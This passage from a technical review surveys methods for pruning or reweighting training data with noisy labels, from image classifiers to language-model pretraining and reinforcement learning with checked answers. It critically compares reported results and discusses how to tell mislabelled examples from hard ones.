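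Reducing an example's weight is less drastic than removing it. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) calculates each weight from the probability of the assigned label and the highest probability of any class. The formula has three adjustable parameters, which the method updates after every training batch using one batch of validation data. The validation labels don't have to be clean, and no weight reaches zero. But a mislabelled bird and a correctly labelled rare dog get the same weight if they have the same two probabilities, so the method limits the harm of confusing them but doesn't tell them apart.

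### Reducible loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, choose the examples that should most improve predictions on other data. Their method, RHO-LOSS, uses a second model trained on held-out data. It scores an example by its reducible loss:

$$\text{loss under the current model} \;-\; \text{loss under the held-out model}$$

The table gives invented losses for four examples.

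| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog, already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hard dog, learnable from other dogs | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bird labelled "dog" | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Rare dog, nothing similar held out | 3.0 | 3.4 | −0.4 |

The bird has the highest current loss but the lowest score, because the held-out data do not support its label. The hard dog has the highest score because a model trained on other dogs can recognise it.

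The score comes from Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be the data the network has trained on so far, $H$ the held-out data, and $L(y \mid x; D)$ the loss on an example after learning from $D$. For an ideal Bayesian learner, training on the example $(x, y)$ would lower the total loss on $H$ by

$$L(y \mid x; D) - L(y \mid x; D, H)$$

An example therefore helps to predict the held-out labels exactly as much as the held-out labels help to predict the example. Computing the second term would require retraining a model on $D$ and $H$ after every update, so RHO-LOSS instead trains one model on $H$ alone before the main training begins. This is a rough approximation. On a set of handwritten digits, the final method's ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from the most faithful version the researchers could compute.

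At each step, RHO-LOSS draws a large random batch and trains on the tenth of its examples with the highest reducible loss. Examples it skips can be drawn again in the next epoch. With 10% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, the network reached 91% accuracy, against 85% for random selection and 28% for selecting the highest losses. However, RHO-LOSS set aside half of the training set to train the held-out model, so it used labels that the random baseline did not.

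The comparison on the web-labelled Clothing1M data is fairer because the baseline trained on all the data and the held-out model used a tenth of the same noisy data. RHO-LOSS reached 72% accuracy against the baseline's 70%, which also shows that it doesn't need clean labels. For small datasets, one can train a model on each half and use it to score the other half. This needs no extra data and brought similar speed-ups on clean datasets.

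Scoring ten examples for every one used takes about 3.3 times as much computation as the training step itself, although other machines can do the scoring in parallel. On Clothing1M, RHO-LOSS still matched the best accuracy of random selection with 2.7 times less computation, including the training of the held-out model, because it needed so few steps.

The main weakness of RHO-LOSS is that it can give a low score to a rare example whose label is right. The held-out model was trained on nothing like the rare dog in the table, so the dog scores nearly as low as the bird. Mindermann and colleagues regard this as desirable, since rare inputs seldom appear at test time. They tested RHO-LOSS on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 80 classes kept only 6% of their images. Compared with random selection, RHO-LOSS chose somewhat fewer images from those classes, and selecting by loss chose more.

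If Feldman is right, this can be harmful when many subpopulations are too rare to appear in a small held-out set. Mindermann and colleagues call for research on how the method affects minority groups, and suggest training the held-out model on data in which all groups are well represented. Systematic labelling mistakes also cause problems. If most whales in the held-out data are labelled "fish", the held-out model learns that label, and whales labelled "fish" get a high score.

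### Keeping wrong labels that the network can correct

Some methods correct labels during training. They use the assigned label only if the network is confident about the example, and also train the network to give the same prediction for altered versions of each image. A mislabelled image of a bird then tends to get the same prediction as correctly labelled images of similar-looking birds. So a wrong label does little harm with these methods, as long as the pruned set contains correctly labelled images that look similar.

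Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy*, choose the subset with this in mind. Their method, Prune4ReL, first trains a network for a short warm-up, such as 10 epochs on CIFAR-10. For every training image, it then adds up the network's confidence in the selected images that closely resemble it, weighted by similarity. If this neighbourhood confidence is $C_i$ for image $i$, the method looks for the subset that maximises

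$$\sum_i \tanh(C_i)$$

The tanh function flattens out, so each additional neighbour adds less. If the network has a confidence of 0.9 in each of three near-identical dog images, the first adds about 0.72 to their neighbourhood's score, the second 0.23 and the third 0.04. The method builds the subset one image at a time, choosing images that the network is confident about and whose neighbourhoods are still poorly covered.

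This gives rare examples some protection. A rare dog with a confidence of 0.4 and no selected neighbours adds 0.38, more than the second ordinary dog. But the score uses the network's highest probability for any class and ignores the label, so a rare dog labelled "cat" is just as likely to be selected, and it has no neighbours to correct its label.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 with human labels, about 40% of them wrong. Every network was trained with SOP+, one of these label-correcting methods. The Prune4ReL figures are for a version that balances the classes.

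| Selection | 20% kept | 40% kept | 60% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 55.7 | 60.8 | 64.4 |
| Smallest loss | 48.5 | 59.8 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| Middling difficulty | 46.4 | 54.6 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Most forgotten | 38.0 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| Longest gradients (GraNd) | 11.0 | 19.0 | 38.7 | 62.1 |
| Prune4ReL | 52.9 | 60.1 | 64.1 | 66.2 |

Prune4ReL has a clear lead only when it keeps a fifth of the data. When more is kept, selecting the examples with the smallest losses works almost as well here. That method did badly on CIFAR-10 with 18% wrong labels, though, where it reached 77.6% accuracy with a fifth of the data, against 87.5% for a random fifth. The rule that selects examples of middling difficulty, defined as those at a typical distance from their class average, does no better than random selection. A different rule for selecting middling examples did much better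 in the tests by Horváth and colleagues, so the results seem to depend heavily on how one measures difficulty.

Two subsets with equally many wrong labels can differ in how easily the network corrects those labels. Pruning CIFAR-10 to a fifth of its size with either Prune4ReL or forgetting counts left a subset with 17% wrong labels. The network corrected 90.3% of the wrong labels in the Prune4ReL subset and 61.7% in the forgetting-count subset, leaving about 1.6% and 6.5% of all labels wrong.

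Prune4ReL needs no clean data, and it selects examples fast enough to handle a million images. But it depends on the label-correcting method, which adds computation to training. *Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tested Prune4ReL with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform label noise, training on the half that Prune4ReL selected gave 32.7% accuracy, while training on a random half gave 47.2%.

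### Following a reference loss curve

Qin and colleagues propose AlignPrune, which scores each example by the shape of its loss curve instead of the size of its loss. It records the average loss on a small reference set after every epoch. An example's score is the correlation between its own losses and those averages, usually over the last 25 epochs.

Suppose the reference loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. If the loss on a rare dog falls from 4.0 to 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, its correlation with the reference loss is 1, even though it stays far above the average. A mislabelled bird with losses of 3.0, 3.3, 3.5 and 3.2 has a correlation of about −0.5. But a mislabelled example that the network learns early would also have a falling loss, so it might get a high score.

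The reference set is the official validation set if there is one. For CIFAR, it is 10,000 correctly labelled images taken from the training set. Just ten clean images gave nearly the same accuracy except when 80% of the labels were wrong, and 20 were enough even then. The method also worked with a reference set of small-loss examples chosen from the noisy data. Accuracy barely changed when up to 30% of the reference labels were deliberately made wrong, then fell from 56.2% to 53.7% when 40% were.

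AlignPrune replaces loss with correlation as the selection criterion in existing methods that choose which examples to train on anew in every epoch. One of these, InfoBatch, normally drops some of the examples with below-average loss, which keeps most of the wrong labels in training. With AlignPrune, it drops examples with below-average correlation instead. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the methods skip half of the usual training presentations.

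| Method | Original labels | Human, 40% | Uniform, 20% | Uniform, 50% | Uniform, 80% | Asymmetric, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 78.2 | 56.1 | 71.4 | 58.6 | 39.8 | 63.3 |
| One random half | 72.1 | 51.8 | 64.0 | 47.2 | 22.9 | 54.6 |
| New random selection every epoch | 75.3 | 54.1 | 70.4 | 59.5 | 40.7 | 64.8 |
| Dynamic Uncertainty | 74.1 | 59.7 | 71.4 | 61.7 | 22.8 | 66.5 |
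| InfoBatch | 77.7 | 56.0 | 71.3 | 60.5 | 42.2 | 65.2 |
| InfoBatch with AlignPrune | 78.5 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 62.0 | 42.6 | 68.6 |

The paper describes its uniform noise as moving labels to the next class. That can't be right, because a network could hardly reach 39.8% accuracy if 80% of each class had the same wrong label.

AlignPrune improves on InfoBatch most under human and asymmetric noise, where loss is a poor guide. Dynamic Uncertainty comes within one point of AlignPrune on the human labels without using any clean data. But this fluctuation-based score needs a training run before it can prune, fails at 80% noise, and removed whole classes in the tests by Vysogorets and colleagues. On two large web datasets, AlignPrune's average gain over InfoBatch was only 0.5 points. AlignPrune adds very little work per epoch, and total training time fell because it skipped more examples.

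Part of the gain is hard to explain. InfoBatch gives extra weight to the examples it keeps with below-average scores, so that on average every example has the same influence as in full training. AlignPrune retains this correction, which should restore the average influence of the wrong labels too. Perhaps the network memorises a label less easily when it is trained on that label less often. Always dropping low-scoring examples, rather than dropping each with a probability of one half, improved accuracy when some labels were wrong but lowered it when all were correct, so some correctly labelled examples with low scores are evidently useful.

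Qin and colleagues also compared mislabelled examples with the correctly labelled ones with the highest average loss. Early in training, the two groups had nearly indistinguishable losses. The hard examples' losses then fell steadily and stayed more correlated with the reference, while the mislabelled examples' losses were erratic and had low or negative correlations with it. This supports the idea behind the score. But the curves describe whole groups, and the analysis doesn't show how many hard examples the method drops or whether those include rare ones.

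Adding SOP+ to AlignPrune raised accuracy on the human labels from 60.7% to 67.6%. InfoBatch with SOP+ reached 66.8%, so correcting labels mattered more than choosing examples well. But with 80% uniform noise, adding SOP+ lowered AlignPrune's accuracy from 42.6% to 32.9%.

### Hardness, progress and deterioration

An example's loss can also show whether the network is still learning it. Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sample Hardness*, track this with a method called LeDAS. It smooths each example's loss and its change from one round to the next. If these smoothed values are $\bar\ell$ and $\bar\Delta$, the three signals are

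$$\text{hardness} = \bar\ell, \qquad \text{progress} = -\bar\Delta, \qquad \text{deterioration} = \max(\bar\Delta, 0)$$

LeDAS rescales each signal to between 0 and 1, computes a weighted sum of the signals, and trains on the examples with the highest sums. Examples it has not selected for a long time get a capped bonus. A small network sets the weights and gets a reward whenever the average loss on the full training set falls.

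On datasets with their original labels, LeDAS did much better than choosing a new random subset every epoch. With half of CIFAR-100, it reached 79.4%, against 75.3% for random selection and 78.2% for full training. With 60% of ImageNet, it reached 76.7%, against 76.4% for full training, and cut computing time from 140 to 84.9 GPU hours. Selection reportedly took only 0.114 hours, which seems low for a method that has to evaluate the loss on the full training set.

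Ranking examples by the three signals alone would probably put mislabelled ones too high. Suppose a mislabelled bird has a loss of 4.0, rising by 0.1 per round, a rare dog has a loss of 3.0, falling by 0.2, and an ordinary dog has a steady loss of 0.1. With equal weights, the bird's total is 0.67, the rare dog's 0.58 and the ordinary dog's 0.11. The bird comes first because its hardness and deterioration are both at the maximum. The reward doesn't discourage this, since memorising wrong labels also lowers the training loss.

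For their test with noisy labels, Gan and colleagues added a fourth signal, which measures how well an image matches its class name according to a model trained on captioned pictures. With this signal, LeDAS reached 45.6% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with 20% label noise, using 30% of the data, against 36.1% for random selection in every epoch. The added signal needs no clean labels but requires an outside model. The paper gives no result for noisy labels without it, so the improvement can't be credited to progress and deterioration.

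Even with the original labels, the signals overlap considerably. With 30% of Tiny ImageNet, using hardness alone gave 45.8% and using all three signals gave 45.9%. With half of the data, the figures were 48.0% and 49.1%.

### When random selection is as good

In tests by Qin and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform label noise, training on a new random subset every epoch gave 59.5% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for one fixed random half. Redrawing the subset was also slightly better than training on the full set, probably because the network saw each wrong label less often and memorised fewer of them. A pruning method that only beats a fixed random subset may therefore be no better than redrawing the subset every epoch.

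Random selection is also hard to beat when few labels are wrong and the training method corrects them. Park and colleagues used DivideMix, another label-correcting method, to train networks on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 18% of which were wrong. Training on a random 80% of the data gave 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for Prune4ReL. With 20% of the data, the difference was only 0.6 points. A random subset contains both easy and hard examples, and its correct labels help the network fix the wrong ones.

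Selecting examples can also take more computing time than it saves. Kaddour, Key and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS in *No Train No Gain* (2023) by training BERT from scratch on web text with fixed amounts of computing time. After six hours, the model averaged 75.7 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, compared with 77.1 for ordinary training on random batches. After 24 hours, the scores were 77.8 and 78.3, a difference within the variation between runs. Ordinary training matched RHO-LOSS even when the researchers didn't count the time spent on selection.

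## Do these scores carry over to language models?

The scores described earlier compare a network's output with one assigned class over many epochs. They carry over fairly directly when researchers fine-tune a language model as a classifier, although the training record is shorter. Pretraining text and open-ended answers have no single class label, so they need other measures. Most studies of those measures tested only whether training on the selected data raised a benchmark score. The best evidence on separating errors from hard examples comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have checked reference answers and software tests directly.

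### What replaces the label and the epochs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Each prediction is a classification with the whole vocabulary as its classes, often more than 50,000 of them. The "label" is whichever token the writer used. If $x_i$ is that token, its loss is $-\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$, where $x_{<i}$ is the text before it. The perplexity of a passage of $n$ tokens is the exponential of its average loss:

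$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

Many contexts allow more than one reasonable next token. After "she poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are fine, so a high loss on either is no sign of an error. A high loss can also come from a typing mistake, a false statement or a fact that is correct but rare. A small model may give a lower probability to "Funafuti" as the capital of Tuvalu, which is correct, than to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a common mistake. Ranking by loss would then make the correct statement look more suspicious.

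During pretraining, the first long phase of training on general text, a model sees most passages about once, so researchers can't count forgetting events over repeated presentations. They can instead save the model at intervals and compute each saved version's loss on the same text. Fine-tuning lasts a few epochs, as it did for data maps. For open-ended answers, such as solutions to maths problems, researchers usually replace correctness with the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that a checking program accepts.

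### EL2N on fine-tuned classifiers

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2022), in *BERT on a Data Diet*, applied EL2N and GraNd to BERT on MultiNLI, which consists of sentence pairs, and AG's News, in which the model sorts news items by topic. They averaged the scores over five runs, then fine-tuned new models on the highest-scoring examples.

Subsets chosen using scores from the first few hundred updates could be worse than random ones. On MultiNLI, the 70% of examples with the highest early scores had an extremely uneven mix of labels. This is probably because the new output layer starts with random parameters and favours some classes by chance, which raises the error on the others. The researchers concluded that the scores need at least one epoch of fine-tuning.

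Even then, training on the highest-scoring MultiNLI examples worked worse than training on random ones until the subset reached about 60% of the data. On AG's News, the highest-scoring examples were better than random ones even in small subsets. Removing the examples with the very highest scores helped on both tasks. Training on the highest-scoring 70% of MultiNLI, minus the top 4% of the dataset (about 15,700 pairs), gave higher accuracy than training on the full dataset. A similar cut on AG's News only matched the accuracy of the full dataset.

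Fayyaz and colleagues print three of the highest-scoring examples from each dataset, and at least five of the six look mislabelled. A report on gunmen kidnapping a television producer is labelled "sports", and "you were very fortunate" is labelled as implying "You were very unfortunate". The sixth, about a champion gymnast promoting a tour, is labelled "business", which is defensible. All six scores are about 1.41, the maximum.

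But these six come from the extreme end of the ranking, and nobody counted how many of the 15,700 pairs had wrong labels. The gain in accuracy could therefore have come from removing mostly errors, or from removing a mixture of errors and hard pairs that BERT could not use.

### Selecting passages for pretraining

*When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared three scores on 7.6 billion tokens of web text, cut into passages of 2,048 tokens: perplexity, EL2N averaged over the tokens of a passage, and a memorisation score. To compute the memorisation score, the researchers gave a model the first 32 tokens of a passage and measured what share of the next 32 it reproduced. Unlike Feldman and Zhang's score, this one does not compare models trained with and without the passage, so it is also high for text that is easy to predict.

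For each score, they kept the lowest, middle or highest part of the ranking, at sizes from 10% to 70% of the data, and trained new models with 124 million parameters. The easiest passages were never the best choice. The best subset was the middle half by perplexity. Training on it lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.97% compared with training on all the data. The best subsets by EL2N and memorisation were about as good as random ones.

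Perplexity's lead over EL2N may come more from the size of the model used to compute it than from the measure itself. The best perplexity ranking came from a model with 52 billion parameters, while the EL2N scores came from models with 124 million. With half of the data, perplexity beat EL2N by 1.33%. But computing perplexity with the largest model instead of a 124-million-parameter one made a difference of 2.2%, so EL2N might have done as well as perplexity from a model of the same size.

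Selecting passages in the middle of the perplexity range removes those with the highest perplexity, which could be garbled text or correct text on an unusual subject. Marion and colleagues did not test whether their scores distinguish the two. Their held-out text also came from the same web crawl as the training text, with the same filters, so a model that predicts it well may have learned some of its errors.

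### Sorting tokens by how their loss changes

A passage can contain both useful and worthless tokens, so Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, looked at each token's loss. They trained a small language model further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, saved it after every billion, and computed each saved model's loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses and counted a change of more than 0.2 along the line as a rise or a fall. They sorted the remaining tokens by whether the final loss was above or below average.

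| Loss over training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stays low | 51% |
| Falls | 26% |
| Rises | 12% |
| Stays high | 11% |

Because the model did not train on these tokens, a falling loss means that it learned something useful from other text. These losses are therefore not distorted by memorisation, which spoils late epochs in a classifier. But a loss that stays high can still mean either an error or a correct token that nobody could predict, and Lin and colleagues attribute persistently high losses mainly to unpredictable tokens.

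They also looked at tokens whose loss kept fluctuating. Most came from chaotic text, such as gibberish, timetables and lists of references. Others were ordinary conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks, for which fluctuation may be normal. They give no counts, so we can't tell how reliable fluctuation is as a sign of bad text.

"Rho-1: Not All Tokens Are What You Need" describes a method that trains only on the tokens with the highest excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus that of a reference model. The formula is the same as for reducible loss, but the reference model learns from carefully chosen, high-quality text instead of a random held-out sample. With 60% of the tokens selected, average accuracy on nine tests, mostly of maths, rose from 21.6% to 38.1%.

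Much of this gain probably came from steering the model towards text like that in the reference set, which included synthetic maths problems that the baseline never saw. When the researchers trained the reference model on the same web text instead, the best result on a slightly different set of tests was 24.8%, compared with 21.5% without selection. In that experiment they dropped tokens on which the reference model had a high loss or high entropy, so they removed hard tokens as well as faulty ones. Neither experiment tested whether the method can tell faulty tokens from hard ones.

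### Borrowing the record of a small model

Recording every example's loss throughout the training of a large model takes a lot of compute. In *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with only 70 million parameters on 262,040 maths problems with worked answers, and recorded each answer's loss as training went on. They grouped the loss curves into 100 clusters and drew the same number of examples from each, or the whole cluster if it was too small. They prove that, under certain assumptions, examples with similar loss curves under the small model also have similar gradients under the large one.

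A model with 410 million parameters did better when trained on 30,000 examples, or 11% of the data, than when trained on the full set for the same number of steps. A model with 2.7 billion parameters averaged 55.8% on three tests similar to the training data when trained on 50,000 selected examples, compared with 52.9% for a random 50,000 and 55.1% for all the data.

Equal sampling protects rare kinds of problem because it takes as many examples from a small cluster as from a large one. It would also protect wrong answers if they formed a small cluster. The study measured only benchmark scores, as did Gan and colleagues when they used LeDAS to fine-tune a language model on half of a maths dataset. A simple test would be to corrupt some answers on purpose, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with their probes, and see which clusters the corrupted examples fall into.

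### Pairs of answers that people have compared

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with a label for the one that a person preferred. A reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$, usually by treating the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The preferred answer's score minus the other's is a margin, so one could average it over training as AUM does. The formula partly determines what a negative average would mean. Suppose 70% of people would prefer A, and the model has learned this. If the one person asked preferred B, the margin is $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or about −0.8, but the label is not a mistake because the pair is contested. If 98% of people would prefer A and someone clicked on B by accident, the margin is about −3.9.

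Contested pairs should therefore have margins near zero, and clear-cut pairs mislabelled by accident should have strongly negative ones. But a correctly labelled difficult pair can also have a strongly negative margin. For example, if one of two long proofs contains a subtle error but is better written, the model may confidently prefer it even though the label correctly favours the other. Asking more people would show whether a pair is contested, but a difficult pair needs an expert. These predictions come from the formula, and confirming them would require labels checked by hand.

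### Why an unsolved problem teaches a model nothing

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers trains a model on problems that have a reference answer or a set of tests. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, then computes the advantage of each answer from its reward $r_k$ and the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

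$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers pass, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If none passes, all the advantages are zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. In a classifier, by contrast, a label to which the network assigns almost no probability produces one of the largest gradients.

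In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong reference answer inactive if the model never produces it and active if it sometimes does. An inactive one wastes computation, but an active one does more harm because training rewards the model whenever it gives that answer.

Problems with low pass rates are common. In *Big-Math* (2025), a collection of about 250,000 maths problems, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 36.5% of the problems less than a fifth of the time. Many developers drop the problems that a model never solves. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) removes those that strong models never solve, because they "may be impossible to solve". Such a filter also removes hard problems with correct answers, some of them only by bad luck, since a problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a 43%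 chance of going unsolved in eight attempts.

### Checking the reference answers

A wrong reference answer or a faulty checker can make a problem look unsolvable. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) lists ways checking programs reject correct maths answers, such as by reading only the first or last boxed result.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) found wrong answer keys in its training data and used a strong model to look for more. The model confirmed about 80% of the answers with one attempt per question, and another 8% with four more attempts at the rest. The remaining 12% or so must include both wrong keys and questions too hard for the checking model.

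*Magistral* (2025) uses agreement among a model's answers to look for wrong reference answers. It samples 16 answers to each problem, removes the problems that are still unsolved, and then removes any remaining problem where most answers agree with one another but not with the reference. A model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time, so agreement on an answer other than the reference suggests that the reference is wrong. But a model can make the same mistake 16 times, for instance by overlooking a condition in the question.

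*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) checked an earlier dataset in which every reference answer was supposed to be wrong. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the answers by hand and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had not recognised the same answer in a different format. A fuller check using language models removed 16.4% of the dataset. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the final verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

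They then trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on the 12,769 problems whose answers really were wrong. Its accuracy on three groups of maths tests was 8% to 10% lower than after training on correct answers. But during training it earned more than twice as much reward on the wrong answers as on correct ones. The wrong answers had come from the same model before training, so they were easy for it to reproduce. Judged by pass rate, these problems would have looked easier than the correctly labelled ones.

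Natural errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions and the database queries that answer them. One person proposed corrections and another verified them, and 372 examples (62%) needed correcting. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Correcting reference answers during training

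Yang and colleagues try to correct wrong reference answers with the model's own answers. After each epoch, their method records the model's most common answer to each problem and the share of samples that gave it. After an initial phase, it replaces the reference with the current most common answer if that share has been rising and the same answer has been the most common after more epochs than any other. The first condition resembles confidence tracking, which follows whether a classifier's probabilities rise or fall.

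The method relies on an effect also seen in image classifiers. When half of the reference answers were wrong, the model's majority answers became more accurate early in training, even on the mislabelled problems, because the model was learning from the correctly labelled ones. Later, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind. With 800 problems and 50% inactive noise, the method raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 36.1% to 44.9%. With 10% noise, the gain was 0.4 points.

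The experiments don't show whether the method can tell a problem with a wrong reference answer from one that is too hard for the model, because the researchers inserted the wrong answers themselves and excluded problems whose correct answer the model cannot produce. On such a problem, a wrong majority answer could become more common and replace a correct reference. The model would then be rewarded for giving that wrong answer and would give it even more often.

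*DE-Venus* (2026) describes a later version that also tracks how often the model produces the current reference answer, and replaces that answer only if the new one does better by a set margin. This could keep a hard problem's correct answer from being replaced if the model is slowly learning to solve it, but not if the model has never solved it.

### An audit of unsolved coding tasks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the two explanations for an unsolved task directly in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They used SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems. For each problem, a model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, which is rewarded based on hidden tests. A test can be unfair because it requires something that isn't in the description, such as the exact wording of a warning.

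Two language models judged every condition that a task's tests impose on a fix, without seeing how often the task had been solved. For each suspicious condition, they wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected an alternative fix that the model writing it considered reasonable. In a training set of 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at 77 tasks. Of those 77, 57 (74%) were flawed, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

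Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the verdicts. Both judged that the description left the tested detail open for 33 of 45 suspicious conditions, including all eight from never-solved tasks. Human labels from a separate study showed a similar contrast, with 61% of never-solved tasks and 21% of sometimes-solved tasks flawed. The 74% figure depends on the model, though. A stronger model would solve more of the hard tasks but leave most of the flawed ones unsolved, so flawed tasks would probably make up a larger share of the unsolved ones.

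As a further test, the researchers added the missing requirement to each of a set of task descriptions. On average, the model then solved these tasks 2.1 more times out of eight, while its results on tasks with unaltered descriptions did not change. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. These tasks had looked hard mainly because their descriptions left out information the model needed.

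Dropping every task the model never solved would remove 40% of the flawed tasks, but those tasks hardly affected training because nearly all their rewards were zero. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 16.6% of the set and 19.5% of the groups with any learning signal. In one of these tasks, the description called for a warning, but the tests required the exact wording of the original. All eight attempts added a warning, and only the two that used that wording earned a reward.

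At least 26% of the different fixes that passed the tests were still wrong, and the share was between 19% and 36% whether the model solved a task once or eight times. The usual signs of difficulty do not reveal these errors, just as they do not reveal the wrong labels that a classifier learns early.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on different sets of 512 tasks and tested it on two other collections. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

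| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |

The audited set scored highest on both tests, though the differences are not large, since individual runs varied by one to three points. It was the same size as the original set and had nearly the same average pass rate. It kept never-solved tasks whose tests were fair, and the model began to solve some of these during training. The runs can't separate the benefit of keeping those hard tasks from the benefit of removing flawed ones.
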